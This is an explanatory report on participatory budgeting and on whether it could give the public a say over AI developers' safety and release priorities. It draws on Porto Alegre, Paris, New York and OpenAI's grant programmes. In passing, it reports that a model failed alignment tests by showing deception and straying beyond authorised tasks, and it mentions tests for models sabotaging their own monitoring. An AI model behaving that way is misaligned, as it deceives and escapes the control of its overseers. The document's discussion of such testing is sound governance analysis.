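# Participatory budgeting and public influence over AI developers' priorities

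## How participatory budgeting works and what AI developers decide

Participatory budgeting is a recurring process in which members of the public propose, discuss and choose how to spend a stated sum. This sum, called the pot, is usually a small part of the sponsoring government's spending. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began the process in 1989, and thousands of governments have since run versions of it, mostly for local works such as school repairs, parks and paving.

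AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They choose which risks to study, test for and guard against, and how much to spend on each (their safety priorities). They also choose what to release, to whom, when and with what limits (their deployment priorities). Most of the people who live with the results have no part in either choice. The Next System Project's *Participatory budgeting* argues more broadly that people far removed from democratic pressure often make investment decisions, both public and private. Participatory budgeting has been used for more than three decades to address this problem in public investment. Whether it could also let the public direct what AI developers work on depends a good deal on which version of it is used.

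### A year in Porto Alegre

The Workers' Party won the mayor's office in Porto Alegre in the 1988 elections and took over a city that had grown much faster than its services. Abers, Brandão and colleagues (2018), in *Porto Alegre*, report that in 1991 about a fifth of the city's families lived in informal settlements, without secure land title or basic infrastructure. The share was under 2 percent in the central district and 73 percent in the northeast. Public works reached poor areas largely through patronage, with neighbourhood leaders rallying votes for politicians who promised services in return. The party wanted to open up these decisions and put the poor first, but it had no worked-out method and spent its first year in office looking for one.

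The method ran on a yearly cycle. The city grouped its neighbourhoods into 16 budget regions and held open assemblies in every region early in the year. At the neighbourhood meetings, community organisers helped residents draft proposals for small capital works, such as a paved street, a sewer line or a health post. At the regional meetings, officials first had to present what the government had done the year before. Participants then elected delegates in proportion to the number of people present, so neighbourhoods that brought more people got more delegates.

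The delegates met for several months in regional forums and ranked the proposals in separate lists for paving, sanitation, health care and so on. Anyone could attend these forums, according to the policy website SDG16+, but only delegates could vote. Neighbourhoods quarrelled over whose street came first, so the citywide budget council proposed that each forum agree on its criteria before looking at any proposal. This moved much of the argument from particular streets to what counted as need.

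That council, the Municipal Budget Council, was the next stage. Each regional assembly elected two members to it for a one-year term. In its original form, only representatives of civil society held seats. The council approved the division of capital funds among city departments and the formula for dividing them among regions, which took account of need as well as residents' priorities. It then went down the delegates' ranked lists to choose each department's projects. The city published the result as an Investment Plan, which listed every project by region with its expected cost.

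The Investment Plan had no legal force. The elected city assembly still passed the budget law, which for most of the period set capital spending by agency without naming the projects; a requirement to itemise them came only around 2013. A sponsor must carry out a binding result but may set aside an advisory one, so the most famous participatory budget in the world was advisory in law. Administrative changes made it close to binding in practice, and Baiocchi and Ganuza, in *Participatory Budgeting as if Emancipation Mattered*, think later admirers overlooked them. The mayor created a budget office above the departments so that a department head could not quietly drop a project. Each department had to send staff to the meetings to help residents prepare workable proposals. If a technical problem forced a change, the change went back to the participants. The city also closed nearly every other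 route for residents to ask it for things, which annoyed elected councillors, many of whom felt sidelined.

Participants could monitor their projects through a yearly book, which showed when they had chosen each project, how the city was paying for it and when it should be finished. They used this kind of information to press the city to finish the work, though many projects still ran late. Abers and colleagues credit this pressure with pushing the mayor's office to build the city's first centralised system for tracking spending.

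The process grew as people saw results. Attendance rose from under 1,000 a year in 1990 to about 40,000 in 1999, according to World Resources Institute's *What if Citizens Set City Budgets*. In 1994 the city added forums organised by theme, such as transport and education, to discuss spending too large for one neighbourhood to consider on its own. The council later examined the whole annual budget, including personnel, though its members lacked the time and technical staff to go through all of it. The council's authority always depended on mayors who wanted it to work, and a later mayor suspended the process in 2017.

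### The version common today

Paris runs a large participatory budget in a form that many cities now use. The city government's 2025 guide (Ville de Paris, 2025) describes a budget of 80 million euros, divided among the districts, with at least a quarter reserved for projects that benefit poorer neighbourhoods. Anyone in Paris aged seven or over, of any nationality, could post an idea on the city's online platform until early February. From mid-February to early May, city staff vetted the ideas for eligibility and feasibility, contacted proposers whose ideas needed rework and estimated each idea's cost. An idea had to serve the general interest, fall within the city's powers and count as capital spending, and it could not involve heavy remodelling of streets. In late May and early June, a committee in each district chose which of the remaining projects would go on the ballot. Residents voted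 in September, online or at ballot boxes around the city.

In Paris, much of the participatory budgeting process happens before anyone votes. Ville de Paris' *Les lauréats 2025* (2025) reports that residents and associations put forward 2,079 ideas. The ballot had 261 projects, about one for every eight ideas, and 104 of them won. The city recorded 162,395 votes.

New York has kept more of the older design. Residents still attend neighbourhood assemblies and serve as budget delegates through the autumn and winter, refining proposals with city agencies before a public vote. The City Council offered $22 million across 22 districts for the April 2026 vote, which was open to voters aged 11 and up (New York City Council, 2026). Districts take part only if their council member chooses to.

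The newer form is much easier to take part in than Porto Alegre's was in the 1990s. Voting online takes minutes, whereas the delegate forums took months, and people who work evenings or look after children can fit it in. Children and non-citizens can vote in both Paris and New York. In *Participatory Budgeting*, Wampler, McNulty and Touchton (2018) point out that cheap channels such as text messages can reach even more people. They worry that when online tools replace meetings, people no longer have to hear why another neighbourhood wants its drains fixed first. They also expect the process to drift towards the middle classes, who find it easier to take part online, though they say the data behind this expectation are thin.

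Baiocchi and Ganuza argue that the bigger loss came when the open meetings and yearly calendar spread around the world mostly without the mechanisms that tied the meetings to government action. In Porto Alegre, participants could change the rules of the process and influence how much money went through it. In the European cases they review, participants often help to set the rules of the meetings, but they do not decide which part of the budget is open to them or how much discretion city staff keep. The budgets tend to be small and discretionary, and residents have plenty of other ways to lobby the city. *The Power of Ambiguity* (Ganuza and Baiocchi, 2012), an earlier article, argues that the idea became so easy to adopt because it had been reduced to a set of procedures that a government of almost any politics could use.

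An AI company would also find the procedures easy to copy. It could put up a website for proposals and hold a vote within months, but it would be much harder to establish an office with the authority to make the company's own departments carry out the result.

### How far it has spread

The fullest worldwide count dates from 2019. It found between 11,690 and 11,825 participatory budgeting processes in 71 countries, according to *Participatory budgeting*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Kotanidis and Recchia, 2024). Europe had roughly 4,600 of these, South America about 3,100, Asia about 2,800, Africa just under 1,000 and North America 178. National law accounts for a good part of the total. Peru requires local governments to run participatory budgeting, and a 2018 Polish law made it compulsory in 66 cities.

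Those figures predate the pandemic. *Orçamentos participativos no mundo*, by Oficina, the group that compiles the count, gives two post-pandemic figures, 10,081 and 4,032. Both are below the 2019 total, but they are so far apart that the size of the fall is hard to judge. Kotanidis and Recchia also report that Brazil, where participatory budgeting began, has largely abandoned it since 2020. They consider today's number difficult to estimate exactly, and it is probably safest to say only that it is in the thousands.

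Oficina's *The World Atlas of Participatory Budgeting* (2021) counts a process only if it covers all or part of an institution's budget, lets the people concerned decide the priorities, and ensures that the institution carries out what they decide. This excludes pure consultations. The institution can be a school, university, association or company as well as a government, and the participants may be a group drawn by lot. An AI developer could therefore run a participatory budget under this definition, provided that it carried out what the participants decided.

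### What an AI developer decides

The main decisions the public might want to influence fall into seven categories. Companies divide the work somewhat differently but follow the same broad pattern.

| Decision | The choice | Who makes it now |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How many chips go to training new models, serving customers, and research, including safety research | Senior executives, within spending plans that the board approves |
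| Research staff | How many people work on which problems | Executives and heads of research, with some freedom for individual researchers |
| Safety testing | Which dangers to test for, how thoroughly, and what result should stop a release | Safety staff and executives, usually under a safety policy that the company wrote itself; outside testers advise |
| Release dates | When a model goes out, or whether it does | Senior executives, sometimes with review by a board committee |
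| Access rules | Who may use a model, at what price, in which countries and with what limits | Product, policy and legal staff, within the law |
| Rules for model behaviour | What a model should refuse, how it handles contested subjects, whose instructions come first | A small group of staff, with approval from executives |
| Philanthropy | Which outside research, charities or public projects receive grants | Executives, or the board of an affiliated foundation |

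Governments limit some of these choices, and customers and investors influence all of them, but members of the public make none of them.

Some of the decisions suit a budgeting process much better than others. Computing power, staff time, testing effort and grants can all be divided, so a company could set aside some of any of them, invite proposals, estimate what each would require and let people choose. A release date can't be divided this way. People could vote on whether to delay a model or on what a chatbot should refuse to discuss, but that would be a referendum or a consultation, not a choice among costed projects competing for a fixed sum. Public money could influence a release decision indirectly by paying for a test that the company would not otherwise have run, but only if the company has committed to act on the results.

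### How a company differs from a city

Porto Alegre's unenforceable plan held in large part because residents elect the city government. When an opposition candidate, José Fogaça, ran for mayor in 2004, he promised to keep the participatory budget and improve it, and Abers and colleagues judge that he could not have won without that promise. At an AI company, the chief executive answers to a board, which usually answers to shareholders. Users can switch to a competitor, which puts some pressure on the company over the products they buy but hardly any over which risks it studies. People who never use the product can't apply even that pressure.

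A city's budget is public, at least in outline. Residents can see the total, work out what share is set aside for participatory budgeting, and check later whether the money was spent as planned. Precise figures can still be hard to get, as Abers and colleagues found when they looked for what Porto Alegre had spent. Companies treat much of the equivalent information as a trade secret. An outsider who wants to know what share of an AI developer's computing power goes to safety research generally has to rely on what the company chooses to disclose.

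City projects are also local and visible. Someone who voted for a paved road can go and look at it, and the beneficiaries live nearby, so it is fairly clear who should have a vote. A layperson cannot check a study of whether an AI model deceives its testers just by looking at it. The study's possible benefits also extend to everyone, including people in countries where the company has no office or customers.

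Abers and colleagues conclude that participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre worked well for small neighbourhood works, such as paving roads, and less well for large works or long-term planning. When a major ring road came up, participants decided that the city should pay for it with an outside loan so that it would not compete with their other projects for municipal money. Most of an AI developer's decisions are more like large projects such as the ring road than small neighbourhood works.

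None of this rules out a participatory budget at an AI developer, but it does mean that the company would have to build on purpose several things that a city gets from elections, public accounts and geography. The parts of the process, taken in order, show where:

1. The pot: how much money, computing power or staff time the public controls, and which decisions come with it.
2. The participants: whoever turns up, or a group drawn by lot.
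3. The vetting: who decides which options reach the vote.
4. The judgement asked of people: whether they can weigh choices that are technical and partly confidential.
5. The count: how votes turn into an allocation.
6. The effect on spending: whether the money goes anywhere it would not have gone anyway.
7. The ways the process fails: a sponsor or an organised group takes it over, or it carries on with nothing left to decide.
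8. The commitment: what could oblige a company to carry out a result it dislikes.

The evidence on each of these determines whether the public could gain real influence this way, and under what conditions.

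## The money and decisions put in the public's hands

A participatory budget can change only what its money can pay for, so a small budget limits people to small projects, and a sponsor that dislikes their choice loses little by carrying it out. The source of the money matters as much as the amount, because whoever controlled it before usually still decides what it can be spent on and whether to renew it the next year. High turnout and a fair count don't make up for excluding the decisions people care about.

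### Three cities' pots

Porto Alegre, Paris and New York have offered residents very different sums. One Project, a group that wants democratic control of AI and the wider economy, gives a figure for Porto Alegre of up to $160 million in a single year in its manifesto *How to Make AI Serve the Public*. The manifesto doesn't give the year, and Abers and colleagues had trouble finding precise figures, so it is safest to treat that sum as a ceiling.

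| City | Pot | Share of the city's capital spending | Who controlled the money before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre | Up to $160 million in one year | In principle, all new works | The mayor and city departments |
| Paris | €80 million in 2025 | About 5 percent | The mayor and city council |
| New York | $22 million for the April 2026 vote, across 22 districts | Well under 1 percent | Individual council members, as discretionary funds |

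The gap is wider per resident. Porto Alegre had about 1.3 million people in the 1990s, so its largest participatory budget came to roughly $120 per resident. The Paris budget is about €38 per resident. A New York council district has around 170,000 people and an average of $1 million to allocate, or about $6 per resident. The $1 million can pay for a playground or some school repairs but not a sewer system, which nobody in New York can propose anyway.

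The source of the money also determines whether the process can move it from rich areas to poor ones. Porto Alegre's needs-based formula covered the whole city, so the outskirts could gain at the expense of the better-served centre. In New York, each council member offers discretionary money for use inside the district, so rich and poor districts never compete for the same funds. The member could have spent that money alone and can go back to doing so the next year. Paris draws on the citywide budget, so it can reserve a quarter of its participatory budget for projects that benefit poorer neighbourhoods.

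All three cities mostly limit the choice to capital spending. Residents can choose a new health post, but the city has to pay the nurses from other funds. An AI developer could easily reproduce this problem by letting the public fund a one-off study of a danger while the company alone decides whether anyone works on it permanently.

The public's influence over an AI developer's priorities depends a good deal on whose money it allocates. Grants from a company's charitable arm can pay outside researchers, but they don't let the public reassign the company's own engineers or chips. A share of the company's computing power could do more for safety research than cash, since outsiders often can't buy access to unreleased models. Tax money would be harder for the company to take back, but it could pay for resources inside the company only if the company agreed to sell them.

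### Which decisions fit a budget

A decision suits participatory budgeting when people can buy more or less of something, someone can estimate the price beforehand, and funding one option leaves money for others. Grants for safety research easily meet these conditions. A developer could set aside $20 million, invite proposals on detecting deception in models or preventing them from helping people build weapons, and fund as many as the money covers.

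Participatory budgeting can also cover testing effort, if the company counts it in staff-months and computer time. The public might want two more months of testing on how a chatbot treats distressed teenagers and accept less testing of another kind. Computing power for outside researchers is measured in chip-hours, which a company can divide as finely as it likes. Very small allotments are of little use for training a large model, though, so a sensible ballot would offer a few large allotments alongside the small ones.

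The decision to release a model is different. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

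A participatory budget would not have suited this decision, because OpenAI could not have released 40 percent of the model if 40 percent of voters had favoured release. It could have given the model to a few testers first, or limited what the model was allowed to do, but each of those steps is also a yes-or-no decision. The ballot also could not have listed a price, because holding a model back costs the company whatever it would have earned, which nobody knows in advance, and the benefit is harm that doesn't happen. The process would also have been too slow. Paris takes from winter to September to get from ideas to a vote, whereas a company may get worrying test results a few weeks before a launch.

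A worse problem is that items in a budget compete with one another. That is fine when voters are choosing between a new park and a new library, but a safety standard is supposed to hold whatever else people want that year. If "don't release the model that failed its tests" shared a ballot with research grants and free access for schools, it could lose simply because free access for schools was more popular.

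The public can still influence AI developers indirectly by paying for tests. OpenAI had grounds to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed tests, and public funds could pay for tests of dangers that the company has neglected.

Pausing development altogether fits even less well, because its value depends on what competitors do. One Project argues that no company can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals, so it wants one set of rules for all of them. Voters in a process at OpenAI can't make Google pause. One Project would therefore give contested trade-offs and red lines to citizens' assemblies, which are groups drawn by lot that hear evidence and deliberate, and would keep participatory budgeting for allocation decisions "where affected communities can meaningfully assess priorities." This division is reasonable, although it is far from obvious that most safety research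 meets that condition.

### The People-First AI Fund

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has the closest thing to a public fund at an AI developer. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. It therefore has power over both grants, which it can divide, and releases, which it can't. So far it has invited the public to take part only by applying for grants.

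OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) set out a $50 million programme for nonprofits in September. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied, and in December the OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them, an average of about $195,000 each. The money was unrestricted, but OpenAI had asked for projects that supported AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity, and it accepted only groups with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that recipients included journalism organisations, dance companies and a Pittsburgh youth orchestra. The orchestra received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget, and proposed to look into an app that would pair a conductor's remarks with the matching rehearsal clip.

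Outside advisers reviewed the applications, and the board made the final decisions. The board then directed the remaining $9.5 million itself. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists six recipients of that money. Five work in health, including Dollar For, which helps poor patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs. The sixth, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, trains local reporters to use AI. These six grants averaged about $1.6 million, eight times the average grant from the open call.

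The 2026 round had another $50 million. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) changed the subjects to community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. In October the Foundation announced 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C., most of them new. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), they include a legal aid office in Bakersfield that is trying out AI for client intake, a New York group that helps renters navigate eviction, and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable. Grantees don't have to use OpenAI's products, or any AI product at all.

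The Foundation set the sum, the subjects and the eligibility rules in both rounds. A participatory budget would have put at least some of the final choice to a public vote. This became possible in a limited way in 2026, when the fund began accepting community foundations and other bodies that pass grants on to local groups. Such a body could let residents choose among projects, as long as the projects fit the Foundation's subjects and the body could account for the money. That would be a real participatory budget funded by OpenAI money, but residents would be deciding on projects such as legal aid and theatres rather than on OpenAI's priorities.

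Larks (2025), in *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, thought the main criterion for the grants was spreading money across as many politicians' constituencies as possible. One commenter called the list the most "PR-optimized" they had ever seen, but acknowledged that many of the charities do some good. Nobody in the thread offered evidence of how the board decided, so these are only suspicions. Geographic spread proves little, since participatory budgets in cities also spread money around on purpose. The better complaint is that outsiders cannot check the board's reasoning.

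The fund is tiny compared with the Foundation's holdings. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued those holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025: $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. One year's $50 million is 0.03 percent of that total. It is also under 0.04 percent of the earlier valuation of roughly $130 billion that Taylor, the chair of the board, gave in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

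That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation can't spend shares, and it began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Its planned spending is a better measure. In March 2026 Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. The People-First AI Fund is about 5 percent of $1 billion, which is close to the share of capital spending that Paris puts to a vote.

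Almost none of the fund's money has to do with which risks OpenAI studies or guards against. The Foundation pays for work on risks through a separate programme, AI Resilience, which covers biosecurity, the effects of AI on children, and model safety. Under model safety, Taylor lists independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on detecting problems early. All of this work could easily be split into priced projects. A participatory budget meant to influence safety priorities would do better to start with AI Resilience than with the People-First AI Fund.

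### What the Nonprofit Commission asked for

The fund grew out of a request for something much more ambitious. In April 2025 OpenAI asked five outside advisers, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to recommend what its nonprofit should do. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months and reported in July.

The report repeatedly addresses who controls the money. It asks the nonprofit to move "the locus of control toward public stewardship" and to set up regional hubs of community foundations and grassroots groups that would help design funding priorities. It also recommends an emergency fund for struggling civic organisations. The nonprofit would govern the fund, and community partners would help design it. Grantmaking staff would serve fixed terms, with openings for people from the communities concerned.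 Participants in a Southern California listening session went further, saying that OpenAI should support communities "to meaningfully govern" and give them a part in deciding how resources are distributed.

The Commission also wanted outsiders to be able to check what became of their advice. It proposed public dashboards of grants, clear selection criteria, yearly reports that disclosed mistakes, and a record of how public input had changed what the nonprofit did. It suggested that after a year, an independent report card could assess whether "community governance existed as a structure with consequence."

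These recommendations point in a good direction, but they are loose enough that a board could accept most of the report's language and still make every decision itself. "Co-design" can mean that a community group has a veto or that it attends a workshop. The Commission did not specify a sum or share of assets for communities to control, or propose a vote.

The board committed to even less in its reply, which OpenAI published. It thanked the Commission, called the contributions of the community leaders and frontline workers who had spoken to the Commission "valuable input" and promised to keep "listening, learning, and building in partnership," but it did not take up any particular recommendation. The company announced the $50 million commitment the same month, and the Foundation credits the Commission with the idea. Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits*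 adds that the listening sessions and the Commission's recommendations influenced the applications, and the Foundation says community feedback was one reason for the new subjects in 2026.

The Commission quickly got money to the sort of organisations it cared about, but it achieved much less on control of that money. The selection process that the OpenAI Foundation has described for 2025, expert review followed by a board decision, is ordinary philanthropy. According to the Foundation's website, Paul Christiano, an expert on AI safety, joined the board in September 2026. His appointment may well improve the Foundation's safety grants, but it gives the public no new say in them.

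### Where a larger pot could come from

One Project proposes a public AI dividend. Governments would collect a share of AI's productivity gains from developers and every industry that AI transforms, and the public would allocate the money through participatory budgeting. Dividends are usually paid to individuals, but a universal income is only one of the options the public could choose. The Commission had suggested a far smaller version, a trial dividend in one tribal or rural region where automation had displaced workers.

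The money would belong to the public before anyone voted on it, as a city's budget does, so a developer that disliked the result couldn't cancel next year's round. But collecting the money would be difficult. Somebody would have to work out how much of a bank's or a hospital's higher output came from AI, and companies would have good reason to dispute the answer. One Project gives no rate and no estimate of the revenue.

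It's also doubtful how much the dividend would influence AI developers. One Project's examples of what the dividend might pay for include biodefence and retraining, but also child care, public spaces and ecological repair. Voters might reasonably prefer the last three, so even a large dividend could improve many lives without changing any developer's safety priorities.

A less prominent idea in the same manifesto would reach further into the companies. One Project suggests that developers who train models on humanity's collective knowledge should, as a condition of access to it, direct a significant share of their resources to public priorities, which could include chips and staff as well as cash. For a rough sense of scale, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared alongside a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about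 $50 billion in November 2026. One percent of that would be $500 million a year, ten times the People-First AI Fund. One Project compares the condition to the duties US broadcasters once owed in return for using the airwaves. It says industry lobbying gutted those duties over several decades, which is why it also wants the public to own part of the companies.

Under that proposal, a public wealth fund would hold shares in the largest AI developers. *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) reports growing support among US employees for making the companies hand over half their stock. In April 2026, OpenAI published what it calls exploratory ideas for sharing the prosperity from AI, and its *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) invited outsiders to develop them.

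The Foundation's equity stake of about 26 percent in OpenAI was worth $140.2 billion, which implies a value of roughly $540 billion for the whole company. A public fund that owned half the company would hold about $270 billion in shares. If it sold 1 percent of its shares each year, people could allocate about $2.7 billion in proceeds, more than fifty times the size of the People-First AI Fund.

Unlike the other pots of money, a wealth fund would also get votes at the company through its shares. A large enough shareholder can replace directors and so influence decisions that can't be made by dividing a budget, including whether to release a model. For this reason, One Project wants institutions independent of the government of the day to hold a "governing share". It thinks the most likely route is a crisis in which AI companies need a bailout and the public demands equity in return. That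 may be right, but the public would have to wait for such a crisis to get the shares.

Ownership would tie the fund's value to the company's share price, a problem One Project doesn't address. If a failed safety test delayed a profitable model, the fund would lose money and have less to give to projects. People choosing between playgrounds and clinics would therefore have a stake in faster releases. The OpenAI Foundation is already in this position, with nearly all its wealth in a single company whose releases it can halt. Porto Alegre's residents didn't face this conflict, because choosing a safer road didn't threaten the next year's budget. A fund that held shares in many industries would weaken the link, but it would have less influence over any one developer.

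### Keeping some safety spending out of the vote

Wherever the money comes from, someone has to decide whether a minimum of safety work should go ahead regardless of how people vote. One argument for a minimum is that voters can see little of this work. If a test stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen, voters won't notice anything. Another is that many of the people the test protects won't have had a vote.

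Some safety work loses most of its value if it stops and starts. A team that monitors models for deception needs the same people and tools from year to year, and losing one vote could break up the team. Release standards also depend on this work. If the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed had been on a ballot and been voted down, OpenAI would have had less reason to hold the model back, and could have said truthfully that the public preferred something else. The Commission similarly wrote that safety "should be a structural mandate."

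The main argument against a minimum is that a company that sets its own can put every important decision inside the protected portion and leave the public to allocate the rest. Baiocchi and Ganuza made much the same complaint about European cities. A minimum can also become a maximum if managers spend only what the rule requires and tell anyone who wants more to seek it through a public vote.

It is also hard to define safety spending. Filtering rude replies out of a chatbot and testing whether it will sabotage its own monitoring could both qualify, and a company under pressure would be tempted to fill its quota with whichever sold more subscriptions. A fixed sum goes out of date too, because as models improve, testing gets cheaper in some areas and much more expensive in others.

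Most of these objections apply to a minimum that a company sets for itself in dollars. A list of tests that every model must undergo before release would be harder to dilute than a dollar amount, particularly if people outside the company wrote it. One Project proposes that citizens' assemblies set the red lines and experts turn them into standards. The company would pay for these tests from its ordinary budget, and the participatory budget would fund work beyond them.

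The public could then choose which further risks deserve attention, which is the part of safety where its values matter most. Paris reserves money for poorer neighbourhoods and lets residents choose the projects. A developer could similarly reserve part of its pot for safety, so that a study of deception would compete with studies of other dangers but not with free subscriptions for schools.

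## Who takes part

Nearly everyone who lives in a city with a participatory budget may vote in it, but very few do. *Public Spending, by the People* (Hagelskamp, Rinehart and colleagues, 2016) covers 46 participatory budgets in the United States and Canada in 2014–15. Turnout averaged 2.6 percent of the people old enough to vote, and ranged from under 1 percent to 14 percent. *Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting?* (Doherty, Pavel and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that put turnout at 1 to 3 percent in Spain and under 2 percent in New York over six years. By comparison, about 15 percent of adults voted in New York's 2021 mayoral election, which had record low turnout.

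According to the study *Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?*, about 1.3 million people voted in the 2014 participatory budget of Rio Grande do Sul, the Brazilian state whose capital is Porto Alegre. The state advertised on radio and buses, and poll workers approached passers-by at shopping centres and health centres. Even so, 78 percent of non-voters in a phone survey said they hadn't known about the vote.

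| Place | When | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 2014–15 | 2.6 percent of eligible residents on average |
| New York | Six-year average | Under 2 percent of eligible residents |
| Spain | Various years | 1 to 3 percent |
| Porto Alegre | 1999 | About 3 percent of all residents |
| Paris | 2025 | About 8 percent of all residents |
| Rio Grande do Sul | 2014 | 15.2 percent of voting-age residents |

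The Porto Alegre figure counts people who went to meetings, so it reflects more effort than the Paris figure.

Low turnout in participatory budgeting is a problem mainly because voters select themselves. Two percent of a New York council district is about 3,400 people, more than most opinion polls interview. But no pollster chose these voters, so they may differ a good deal from the neighbours who stayed at home, and adding 3,400 more of the same sort wouldn't make the group more representative.

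### New York's voters

New York has some of the best data on who these voters are, because evaluators there surveyed people after they voted. Urban Justice Center's *A People's Budget* covers the 2014–15 round, in which 51,362 people voted across 24 districts. The evaluators collected more than 22,000 surveys and analysed a random sample of 7,420.

| | Participatory budget voters | Local election voters | All residents of the districts |
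|---|---|---|---|
| People of colour | 57 percent | 47 percent | 66 percent |
| Income under $50,000 | 44 percent | No figure given | 45 percent |
| Born outside the US | 28 percent | No figure given | 38 percent |

New York's participatory budget drew a more racially diverse group of voters than local elections did, by ten percentage points, but the group still fell nine points short of mirroring the districts' residents. The comparison with elections helps show whether the process improves on ordinary politics, while the comparison with residents helps show whether the voters can stand in for everyone else. The voters matched residents almost exactly on income but fell ten points short on birthplace.

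Even the favourable comparison is open to dispute. Doherty and colleagues cite other research on New York that found non-white residents were no better represented in the participatory budget than in elections. The surveys also miss more than half of the voters. Hagelskamp and colleagues suspect that people with less education, or who didn't get a survey in their own language, were less likely to answer. If so, the voters were more diverse than the survey respondents. The evaluators were also involved in the process. In *Participatory Budgeting and Community-Based Research*, Kasdan and Markman (2017) describe their own work on these surveys as embedded in the process and intended to improve it. That is no reason to doubt their counts, but someone without a stake in the process should repeat the comparison.

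Participation is more clearly skewed by education. In the 29 North American processes that surveyed their voters, only 39 percent of respondents lacked a college degree, and people with less education were underrepresented in most places. But lower-income households mostly matched or exceeded their share of the population. The two patterns may differ because students and retirees also have low incomes.

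Women made up 62 percent of respondents. Teenagers under 18 and people over 65 were well represented, while people aged 18 to 24 fell more than five percentage points short of their census share in about two-thirds of communities. Newcomers also seem to be scarce. In New York's first round, 78 percent of voters had lived in their neighbourhood for more than eight years, according to the Urban Justice Center's *Participatory Budgeting in NYC* (2012).

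Tiago Peixoto, who has studied participation for the World Bank, thinks critics apply a double standard when they demand that participatory budgets perfectly mirror the population, because they rarely demand this of elected legislatures. On his blog, DemocracySpot, he quotes a calculation by Nicholas Carnes that millionaires made up about 3 percent of American families but a majority of the House of Representatives. Peixoto is right that the alternative matters. At an AI developer, a few executives would otherwise set the priorities, and almost any public vote would be more representative than that. But a company could also cite the vote as the public's verdict, and then it would matter a great deal who voted.

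### Interest and distrust

Surveys of voters can't explain why other people stayed away, so Doherty and colleagues surveyed 1,446 residents of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, whether or not they had taken part. They drew the sample from an online panel to resemble the county's population, and asked how interested each person was in submitting ideas, joining a planning committee, attending a town hall and voting on projects.

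Interest rose with income and education at every stage. On a four-point scale, people with a four-year degree scored 0.20 to 0.28 points higher than those with only a high school education. Once the researchers accounted for such differences, Black and Latino respondents were more interested than white respondents, and Asian American respondents were less interested. Younger people were more interested in every stage except the final vote, where age made no clear difference.

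People who gave their streets, parks and general cleanliness better ratings were more interested in participatory budgeting, even after accounting for income and education. The researchers had expected the most interest in run-down neighbourhoods, because people there had the most to gain. People who trusted their neighbours were also more interested, so participatory budgeting may need some trust to get started, even though it is supposed to build trust.

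In the same survey, people were asked how they would spend $1 million on public spaces, and the most and least interested named much the same kinds of projects. The one clear difference was that the more interested people mentioned streets and traffic less often. An unrepresentative turnout might therefore distort spending less than one would fear. But the answers were only a few words long, and two people who both want better pavements may want them in different parts of town. Expressing interest is also very different from voting. In the survey, 73 percent were somewhat or very interested in voting on projects, while turnout in Chicago's wards is in the low single digits.

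The sociologist Denia Garcia spent more than three years observing participatory budgeting in Rogers Park, the Chicago neighbourhood where the first American process began in 2009, and interviewed nearly 100 residents. La Follette School's *Chicago's participatory budgeting a positive, but incomplete, step toward inclusion* describes how she helped the local alderman's office recruit voters outside a train station by asking passers-by whether they would like to decide how to spend a million dollars on the neighbourhood.

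This raised turnout, but many people refused. The most common reason was that they were running late, and the second was distrust. One man asked in Spanish why he should vote "if you are not going to do it." A Black woman said the money wouldn't go to her part of the neighbourhood. Black and Latino residents were more likely to expect the city to leave projects unfinished or share the money unfairly, which Garcia traces to past exclusion and neglect. The city could spend the money only on infrastructure, so residents who cared most about after-school programmes also had little reason to stop and vote.

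An AI developer would probably face the same suspicion, and asking more people to vote would not remove it. The residents in Garcia's study wanted evidence that the sponsor would do what they chose. Doherty and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to take part when the result was binding and when the budget was larger. An advisory vote over a small budget would therefore tend to attract people who already trusted the company.

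### Voting online

A company would almost certainly hold its vote online. Rio Grande do Sul offers good evidence on how online voting affects participation, because the state lets people vote online or in person on identical ballots. Spada, Mellon and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the internet on participation*, asked online voters in a round before 2014 whether they would have voted without the online option, and estimated from the answers that it raised total turnout by 8.2 percent. In the 2014 round, 69 percent of the online voters who answered an exit poll said they would not otherwise have voted. People may misjudge what they would have done, but most of these voters do seem to have been new.

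*Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* compared exit polls of 1,924 in-person voters and 4,947 online voters in Porto Alegre. The online voters were younger, more often male, richer and much better educated, so they were not the kind of new participants reformers usually hope for. Someone with an undergraduate degree was 20 percentage points more likely to vote online than someone with no formal education.

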